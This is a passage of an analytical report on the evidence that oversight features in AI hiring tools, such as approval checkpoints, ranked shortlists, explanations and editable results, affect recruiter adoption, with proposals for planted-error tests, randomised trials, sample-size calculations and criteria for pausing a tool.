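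If those last two gains multiply, the combined increase is about 70% (1.44 × 1.18 ≈ 1.70), almost exactly what LinkedIn later reported for the whole agent. The match may be a coincidence, since the figures probably cover different users and periods. But better searches and better-written messages could plausibly explain the whole increase without any contribution from approval or correction. Hari Srinivasan, LinkedIn's vice-president of product, gave DeRose a similar explanation, crediting "a much more detailed message on a much more detailed search". Ranking is part of search, but none of these figures separates the effect of the order of the results from the effect of which people appear in them.

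The reduction in profiles viewed is even harder to interpret because sources define it differently. LeadDev describes it as the number of profiles recruiters review before making a decision about a candidate, while ERE Weekly describes it as the number they view for each message a candidate accepts. By ERE Weekly's definition, the number falls whenever candidates accept a larger share of messages, even if recruiters view just as many profiles before sending each one. A 69% rise in acceptance alone would cut it by 41%. If both figures cover the same users, recruiters would need to view only about 36% fewer profiles per message sent to reach the full 62% reduction.

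Viewing fewer profiles is also not clearly good, since it could mean that the first few candidates were excellent or that recruiters had stopped checking the rest. Padmanabhan cites a 48% reduction in time spent reviewing applications as a success, but this is ambiguous too, because recruiters who relied far too much on the tool would also view fewer profiles and spend less time reviewing applications.

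LinkedIn piloted the agent with selected large companies rather than a random sample, and adjusted it as they used it. Kell mentions a survey of the first 55 customers, but the wording leaves it unclear whether 40 of them answered or 40 reported saving at least an hour per role. All these customers received the checkpoints, the evidence for each match and the rating buttons together, so comparing them with people who search by hand can't show which feature, if any, made the difference.

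### A test with 64 applicants

*AI-Driven Decision-Making System for Hiring Process* (Filatova, Zelenchuk and Filatov, 2025) describes a hiring assistant with several of the same features. Its AI agents collect CVs, code tests and answers to questions, check public profiles and score each applicant. A recruiter receives the ten highest-ranked applicants with a report that explains any deductions, and can check the claims, ask for the next batch and make the final decision.

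The researchers tested the system on 64 real applicants for a job as a Python engineer. They report that it needs 1.70 hours per qualified candidate, compared with 3.33 for an experienced recruiter. These are estimates from a formula:

time per qualified candidate = s/(qR) + t/P

Here s is the time needed to screen one applicant, q is the share of suitable applicants, t is the length of a technical interview, and R and P are recall and precision. The researchers assumed that q is one third and t is half an hour.

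The software screened 3.28 applicants an hour. It selected 18 people, including 16 of the 21 whom the experienced recruiter would have interviewed, so its recall was 76% and its precision 89%. With those inputs, the formula gives 1.20 + 0.56 = 1.76 hours, close to the published figure. The recruiter screened 1.07 applicants an hour, which gives 2.80 + 0.50 = 3.30 hours.

The recruiter's recall and precision are both 100% because the researchers used that person's decisions to define who was suitable. The software could at best have matched these scores, and any good candidate the recruiter overlooked counts as a correct rejection. The five people the software missed would have missed out on an interview, and nobody knows how any of the 64 would have performed in the job.

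About two-thirds of the 1.70 hours appears to be the software's processing time, which uses no staff time, but the formula has no separate term for the recruiter's final check. If that check took half an hour for each person the software selected, it would add 0.56 hours per qualified candidate, bringing the total to about 2.3 hours. That is still well below 3.33 hours, so the claim that the system saves time is plausible.

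The test provides much less evidence about control. The researchers did not try removing the final check, hiding the reasons or locking the ranking. They also didn't measure whether recruiters trusted the system or kept using it. An employer might well buy the system because of its estimated cost of $2.29 per qualified candidate, against $50 for the experienced recruiter, but that would not show that control raises adoption. Filatova and colleagues built the system they tested. They recommend a larger test in which at least five experienced recruiters judge each candidate without seeing the system's output.

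### Applicants' trust is a separate question

Bhattacharya and Verbert (2025), in *Let's Get You Hired*, studied a tool that explains hiring decisions to applicants. It compares a person's CV with a job description and gives a matching score. One AI agent then comments as a critical recruiter, another as an encouraging mentor, and a third combines their views. Twenty active job seekers tried the tool while talking to a researcher. They scored it 30% higher on trust and 40% higher on fairness than their past experience of hiring.

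The comparison favoured the tool, because job seekers were rating a tool that coached them alongside their memories of a hiring process that had often rejected them without explanation. There was no control group, and the tool's judgement had no effect on whether anyone got a job. An applicant might feel differently about the same explanation in a rejection email.

In the interviews, 18 of the 20 people linked their trust to the tool's account of how well they fitted the job, which often matched what they already believed about themselves. That match doesn't show that the assessment is right. Many also said they would check the advice before acting on it, so their high trust scores didn't mean they would follow it blindly.

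Even a perfect version of this study would reveal little about recruiters. An applicant wants to know how to improve, while a recruiter needs to choose quickly among many people and defend the choice to a hiring manager. The public is a third audience, and *Knowing How Personnel Selection Algorithms Compare With Human Recruiters* proposes that people judge a selection algorithm partly by whether it hires more or fewer members of disadvantaged groups than human recruiters do. Results like these may help an employer protect its reputation, but vendors shouldn't cite them as evidence that recruiters will adopt a tool.

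### Orders from above and too many applications

Recruiters may use AI tools for reasons unrelated to these features. Several of those interviewed by Surati and colleagues, for example, said they used the tools because they were told to.

For *The Augmented Recruiter*, Ajonbadi, Adekoya and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people at two large Qatari companies in early 2025. At one company, the applicant tracking system won't move a candidate to the next step until the manager has completed the interview report. The employee who leads that company's digital transformation said managers "must follow the procedure", and that everyone might resist the new system at first.

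That stop is much like an approval checkpoint, and it makes adoption harder to measure. If a vacancy can't proceed until a manager clicks something, every manager with a vacancy becomes an active user. Adding the checkpoint will therefore raise the vendor's usage figures even if every manager dislikes it. An employer needs to count voluntary use separately from required use.

Most instructions are gentler. Nicole Lovell leads more than 100 recruiters at Jacobs, an infrastructure company that was one of LinkedIn's early customers. She told DeRose that change management was "a big, big piece of this" and that her recruiters needed to become "power users". She also praised the agent for speeding up sourcing, so training and encouragement may have helped people discover that it was useful. Instructions don't always work, though. In the interviews by Li and colleagues, a vice-president of recruitment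 described "tremendous resistance" to a screening chatbot that asked the same questions her recruiters did.

The other explanation is the volume of applicants. Li and colleagues report that companies generally bought assessment software because they had too many applicants. The same vice-president said that AI assessments were worthwhile only for roles in which her company hired about a thousand people or more. An HR consultant with a background in workplace psychology warned against using the scores as "a hard line threshold", but some teams did so because they couldn't otherwise cope with the number of candidates. Those teams relied heavily on the scores, but that isn't evidence that they trusted them.

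Applicants' use of AI may add to the pressure. One of Josh Bersin's clients told him that almost all its applicants now send CVs that look eerily like the job description. If every CV seems to match, recruiters spend longer reading them and learn less, so a tool sold as able to tell them apart becomes attractive whether or not anyone can correct its results.

The effects of application volume and managers' instructions on adoption are difficult to separate. In the SHRM survey, AI use in HR was almost twice as common in the largest organisations as in the smallest, but large employers have both more applications and more managers who can order people to use a product. Neither factor explains every case. The recruiter in the 2020 interviews bought his own software without being told to, and he was looking for scarce specialists, not sorting through large numbers of applications.

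From these cases, I think employers buy a tool because of volume and cost, and many recruiters start using it because they are told to. Control features could still affect whether recruiters keep using the tool once the pressure eases, but these studies did not follow anyone long enough to find out.

### Grading the evidence

The experiments with HR professionals by Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, Dell'Acqua, Gaudeul and colleagues, Kalff and Simbeck, and the micro1 researchers varied the source of the advice, its accuracy, its bias or the information that came with it. None compared a group that had an approval checkpoint or an editable list with a group that did not. The evidence for correctable results therefore comes mainly from laboratory tasks such as the one used by Dietvorst and colleagues, in which people were much more willing to use a forecasting model when they could adjust its results.

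The most useful evidence that recruiters voluntarily use ranked lists comes from Jobindex, whose recruiters looked at an optional AI list for 63% of vacancies. But Jobindex did not compare it with an unranked list of the same people, so it is unclear whether recruiters valued the order or just wanted 100 names to start from.

The grades below rate only the evidence on trust and adoption. A feature with weak evidence here may still be worth having because it prevents mistakes or because the law requires it.

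| Feature | Best evidence | What it measured | Strength |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Approval checkpoint | Interviews by Ajonbadi and colleagues | Completion of a compulsory step | Very weak. People had no choice, so their use says little about trust. |
| Ranked shortlist | Jobindex records analysed by Kaya and Bogers | Voluntary use of an optional list | Moderate for use. Weak for the effect of ranking, because there was no unranked list. |
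| Stated reason | Kalff and Simbeck's experiment with 410 HR managers | Ratings of a dashboard with and without explanations | Moderate for opinions. Weak for adoption, because nobody had to choose whether to keep the tool. |
| Correctable result | Experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, and later replications | Willingness to use a forecasting model | Fairly strong in the laboratory, with some weaker replications. Indirect for recruiters. |
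| Several features together | LinkedIn's figures for Hiring Assistant | Messages accepted, profiles viewed and review time | Weak for any single feature. The company supplied the figures, and the features came as a package. |

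## Testing the features in a live hiring process

The existing evidence has gaps, so an employer or vendor that wants to know whether these features work will have to test them. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) describe two approaches in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* An auditor can use a checklist to confirm that the tool has a stop button and that reviewers have been trained. Or someone can observe reviewers for a set period and record whether they detect the tool's errors and override them. Observation takes more time and expertise, but it can show whether the oversight works, which a checklist can't.

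### What to measure

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Voluntary use | Share of vacancies in which recruiters use the feature when they are free not to | They may use it only for the jobs it suits |
| Time per approval | Median time between opening an item and deciding | A browser tab left open looks like careful reading |
| Override rate | Share of the tool's recommendations that people change | A low rate can mean a good tool or an inattentive reviewer |
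| Share of overrides that proved right | Overrides that an independent assessor supports, divided by all those assessed | It leaves out every error the reviewer accepted |
| Suitable people below the cut-off | Number found in a random sample | Small samples give very uncertain estimates |
| Selection-rate ratio | One group's selection rate divided by another's | A balanced list can still contain the wrong people |
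| Later performance and retention | Ratings and length of stay at a fixed date after hiring | Nobody has these figures for people the employer didn't hire |

Recruiters may also behave differently when they know they are being tracked. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) describes an experiment on image concerns at work in which workers knew that their use of AI recommendations was being tracked. Its premise is that employees care how others see them because those impressions can affect promotions and layoffs. A recruiter who thinks her manager wants more overrides can easily produce some. These figures are therefore safer for assessing the tool and the process than for ranking individual recruiters.

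Approval times depend on workload as well as care. Kaya and Bogers report that Jobindex tells its recruiters to spend less time on each job in busy periods. A fall in a whole team's approval times may therefore mean only that the team is busy, although rushed reviews are still a risk. A fall for one person in a quiet month is more suspicious.

Many people treat a selection-rate ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. Kaya and Bogers caution that this threshold is a rule of thumb from US guidelines and may not suit the EU. It is also unreliable for a single vacancy. The invented shortlist has a ratio of 0.67, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The same gap across ten similar vacancies would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

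Performance and retention data come closest to measuring what the employer wants, but they arrive late and cover few people. Zhao and Wei warn against treating a missing outcome as a bad one. A candidate who was never interviewed has no interview result, and someone hired in November can't have a six-month record by January. The manager who chose a new employee may also rate that person generously.

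### Whether overrides improve decisions

To judge an override, the employer needs to know what the recruiter thought before seeing the tool's answer. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) review 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty of them had people decide first, see the advice and then decide again. About half used a pair of measures:

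- Relative AI reliance is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right.
- Relative self-reliance is how often people keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

Suppose a recruiter judges 100 applications and then sees the tool's verdicts. She and the tool disagree on 30. Two experienced colleagues, who have seen neither set of answers, conclude that the tool was right in 20 of these cases and the recruiter in 10. She switches to the tool's answer in 15 of the 20 cases where it was right, so her relative AI reliance is 75%. But she keeps her own answer in only four of the 10 cases where she was right, so her relative self-reliance is 40%.

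Her final decisions agree with the tool 91% of the time. She overrode it nine times and was right four times. With the tool, she corrected 15 mistakes and gave up six right answers, so it still helped her overall. The agreement rate doesn't show either of these changes. Better evidence might help her keep more of the six right answers.

Neither measure covers applications that the recruiter and the tool both misjudged from the start, so the colleagues should also read some of the 70 on which the recruiter and the tool agreed. Trust ratings aren't a reliable substitute for these measures, according to Raees and Papangelis. Most of the experiments they reviewed used people without expertise in the task, so employers shouldn't take target scores from those experiments.

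### Planting known errors

An employer can't interpret an override rate near zero without knowing how often the tool is wrong. *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a 2026 paper on AI that builds and tests software, recommends comparing the two rates. In the invented vacancy, a perfect reviewer would override 30% of the recommendations on the shortlist, so one who overrides 2% is missing most of the errors. An employer seldom knows the tool's error rate this precisely, but it can plant test cases with known answers.

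| | Catches most planted errors | Misses most planted errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few overrides | The tool is probably good | The reviewer probably isn't checking |
| Many overrides | The tool or the criteria probably need fixing | The reviewer may be overriding by preference |

Airports already test their security officers this way. Software projects pictures of guns, knives and bombs onto X-ray images of real luggage and records whether the officer notices them. At many airports, officers who miss too many must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* At the European airport they studied, officers caught 88% of the projected threats.

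But officers who rated a sample of those images judged that 34% had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The rate was 65% for images of loose items in a tray and 8% for images of bags. Reviewers can also spot a planted CV, for example if all the test CVs have the same layout. Someone who doesn't review applications should try to pick out the fakes before the employer uses them.

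Each faulty test case should contain one error that the reviewer could find in the documents. The tool's summary might list a licence that the CV doesn't mention, or omit five years of relevant work. The employer needs some errors that favour the candidate and some that count against them, because some reviewers may question praise but accept a rejection. It also needs test cases where the tool's recommendation is correct. Otherwise, a reviewer who overruled every recommendation would get full marks.

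Twenty planted errors are enough for a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 18 of them, the 95% confidence interval for their true catch rate is 68% to 99%. If the reviewer reads 100 applications per vacancy, planting an average of one error per vacancy would provide 20 errors over 20 vacancies. Some vacancies should have none and others two or three, because a reviewer who expects exactly one may read less carefully after finding it.

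Planting more errors produces results faster but changes what the test measures. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises research showing that people detect a smaller share of targets when targets appear in 2% of images than when they appear in 50%. A reviewer who does well in a training session full of errors may still miss them in ordinary work.

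### Planting cases without harming applicants

*Research ethics in correspondence testing* (Zschirnt, 2019) lists several ethical problems with sending fictitious applications to employers: the employers haven't agreed to take part, the researchers deceive them, and the test may entrap them. An employer that tests its own process can avoid some of these problems by telling reviewers in advance that test cases will appear, how often, and what will happen to the results, while withholding only which cases are tests.

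Professional codes also limit deception. According to *Sending politicians fake emails is sometimes necessary* in Times Higher Education, some codes let researchers skip informed consent only if the study would otherwise be impossible and the harm is minimal. Tests that are announced in advance without a date probably come close to that standard, even though reviewers are employees and can't easily refuse. The tests are easier to defend if the results are used for training rather than dismissals.

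Real applicants haven't agreed to take part in the test, and they have the most to lose from it. The Hastings Center's *Was This Job Market Study Ethical?* discusses criticism of an experiment that promoted some job seekers' research on Twitter, including the charge that it could have harmed candidates. A fictitious applicant could do harm by taking a real applicant's place on a shortlist, so the software should add fictitious applicants in addition to the 40 real names and remove them before anyone compares finalists. It should never put an error into a real applicant's record, even briefly. It must also keep the fictitious applicants out of the selection-rate ratio and the data the tool learns from.

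Each test takes a reviewer about three minutes. The employer should add this time to the schedule instead of taking it from real applicants. The system should reveal the test as soon as the reviewer has decided, so that nobody tries to phone a candidate who doesn't exist.

Some tests need no deception. In *Incentivized Resume Rating*, Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019) had employers rate CVs they knew were hypothetical, then used the ratings to match the employers with real job seekers. The employers had a reason to rate carefully because doing so got them better matches. A vendor could use the same method before launch to find out whether reviewers can spot errors, though only hidden test cases would show whether they do so in routine work.

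### A trial that changes one feature

Planted cases test the reviewers. To find out what a feature adds, the employer or vendor has to compare people who have it with similar people who don't, while keeping everything else the same.

| Feature | One group | The other group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approval checkpoint | Scoring waits until the hiring manager approves the criteria | The manager sees the criteria and can object, but scoring doesn't wait |
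| Ranked shortlist | 40 names in ranked order | The same 40 names, shuffled |
| Stated reason | Score with evidence from the application | Score alone |
| Correctable result | Recruiters can reorder the list | Recruiters can't reorder it, but can choose anyone and report errors |

Both groups must keep whatever powers the law requires, including the power to disregard the tool. Zhao and Wei recommend adding two groups: one where people work without AI, and one where the system asks for more information or declines to recommend when it is unsure. Each extra group requires more recruiters, so most employers should start with two groups.

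The trial then has five steps:

1. **Write the plan first.** It should name one main measure and explain how to treat awkward cases. In the first experiment by Aka and colleagues, 32 of the 140 finalists missed their final interview. The benefit was 20.4 percentage points without them and 17.5 points if they counted as failures.
2. **Randomly assign recruiters, not vacancies.** A recruiter who has seen the evidence for one vacancy will remember what to look for in the next. Assigning people separately within each type of job keeps the two groups' work similar.
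3. **Compare the groups as assigned.** If the analysis drops recruiters who ignored the feature, it compares enthusiasts with everyone else.
4. **Use a final assessor who doesn't know which version produced each candidate.** Aka and colleagues used hiring managers for this, but a manager who has approved the criteria or the shortlist already knows too much. Another manager in the same field can interview the finalists without seeing any scores. Interviewing a few randomly chosen people from below the cut-off as well would provide evidence about candidates the tool would have rejected.
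5. **Follow everyone up on the same schedule.** For retention, that might be six and twelve months after each person's start date.

The two groups can still affect each other. If a strong candidate applies for a vacancy in each group and accepts one, the other group loses a possible hire. The trial should record these overlaps, particularly when the jobs are similar.

### How many recruiters the trial needs

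Suppose recruiters use an AI list for 60% of vacancies, and the vendor wants to know whether making it editable raises that to 70%. The usual significance level of 5% means that if editing made no difference, the trial would wrongly report one 5% of the time. Power of 80% means that if the rise is real, the trial has an 80% chance of detecting it. In a guide to sample sizes for education research, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026) give the standard formula for the number needed in each group:

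n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the chosen significance level and power. The square of their sum is 7.85. With rates of use of p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.7, the square bracket is 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45, and the difference squared is 0.01. The result is 7.85 × 0.45 / 0.01, or about 353 vacancies per group.

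That would be enough if every vacancy had a different recruiter. But a recruiter who likes the tool will open it for most of her vacancies, so 20 vacancies from one person carry less information than 20 from 20 people. The within-recruiter correlation measures this similarity. It is 0 if one recruiter's vacancies are no more alike than anyone else's, and 1 if each recruiter always does the same thing. The trial has to multiply its sample by the "design effect":

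design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × correlation

Here m is the number of vacancies per recruiter. With 20 vacancies each and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The trial therefore needs 353 × 2.9, or about 1,024 vacancies per group. Dividing by 20 gives 51.2, which rounds up to 52 recruiters per group, or 104 in all.

| Vacancies per recruiter | Correlation | Vacancies needed per group | Recruiters per group |
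| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.1 | 494 | 99 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 1,024 | 52 |
| 40 | 0.1 | 1,730 | 44 |
| 20 | 0.3 | 2,365 | 119 |

Doubling the vacancies per recruiter from 20 to 40 reduces the number of recruiters needed in each group by only eight. With a correlation of 0.1, each group would need at least 36 recruiters, however many vacancies each recruiter handled.

The correlation is the most doubtful assumption. Naqvi and colleagues give a typical range of 0.01 to 0.10 for teaching programmes and clinical sites, but opening a tool is a personal habit and may be much more consistent. A vendor can estimate the figure from its usage logs before starting. For the expected benefit, it should use the smallest rise that would justify building the feature rather than the result of a small pilot, because pilot estimates are unstable. If that rise is five points instead of ten, the trial needs about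 213 recruiters per group.

*Statistical Considerations for the Design and Analysis of Pragmatic Trials* points out that the formula assumes all recruiters handle the same number of vacancies. A trial with very uneven workloads needs more recruiters than the formula gives. Some recruiters will also leave, so if the vendor expects to lose one in ten, it should start with 58 per group.

Few employers have that many recruiters. An employer with ten, each handling 20 vacancies, could reliably detect only a rise from 60% to about 88%, and even that is optimistic because each group would have only five people. It would learn more from planted cases and samples of candidates below the cut-off, or by joining a vendor's trial.

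A trial large enough to measure use of the features may still be too small to measure better hiring. Detecting a rise in one-year retention from 80% to 85% takes about 903 hires per group if retention is uncorrelated among people hired by the same recruiter, and about 1,246 if that correlation is 0.02. The trial with 52 recruiters would produce at most 1,040 hires per group if each vacancy had one opening.

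### Warning signs and when to pause

After launch, the employer should keep watching for signs that the review has become a formality. The thresholds below are starting points that nobody has tested in hiring.

| Warning sign | Response |
| --- | --- |
| A reviewer approves hundreds of rejections within a minute | Hold them and have a colleague read a random sample |
| Overrides fall towards zero although the tool hasn't improved | Plant test cases and check the reviewer's workload |
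| A reviewer misses more than a third of 20 planted errors | Provide training and add a second reviewer until the results improve |
| Overrides suddenly rise across the team | Ask the vendor what changed and rescore a saved set of old applications |
| A random 60 from below the cut-off contains six or more suitable people | Hold the rejections, find what those people have in common and rescore everyone |
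| The selection-rate ratio stays below 0.8 across many vacancies | Find the stage and criterion responsible |
| Nobody ever reports a problem | Ask reviewers privately, and make sure they can report one without penalty |

The sixty-application threshold comes from the invented vacancy, where a random sample of 60 applications would contain six or more of the 12 missed people less than 1% of the time. The last row is based on *The safety failures we are not instrumenting*, a 2026 paper on hidden failures in AI oversight, which recommends monitoring near misses and how often staff escalate problems.

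When a random sample of decisions reveals a problem, the employer needs to find the people it affected. In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), reviewing the 5% of decisions that scored highest on a measure of bias found 55% of the harmed candidates, while a random review of the same size found 6%. The employer still needs the random sample to estimate how many candidates were harmed and to catch faults the measure wasn't built to detect.

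Someone must also have the authority to stop the tool. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a hiring example in which software scores recorded interviews and poor sound leads to unfairly low scores for some people whose first language isn't English. A hiring manager checks individual recordings and can ignore a score. A technician watches for differences between groups, a compliance officer investigates reports of unfairness, and either of them can stop the scoring altogether. A recruiter who can pause only her own vacancy couldn't fix a fault like this, because it affects every vacancy that uses the software.

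An employer should pause the affected function everywhere, without waiting for a full investigation, in any of these cases:

- The software sends a message or rejection that needed approval and didn't have it.
- The tool misreads a required qualification in the same way in more than one vacancy.
- A large gap between groups persists across vacancies, and nobody can give a job-related reason for it.
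- The vendor changes the model or the scoring without giving the employer a chance to test it.
- The approval records are missing, so nobody can tell who decided what.

Recruiters can continue screening by hand during the pause, and the employer should tell candidates that their applications are still open. Before the tool restarts, a named person should run the corrected version on the applications that exposed the fault and on a saved set that the tool handled well before. The employer should then rescore everyone the fault may have affected and write to those who were wrongly rejected, even if the job is no longer open.
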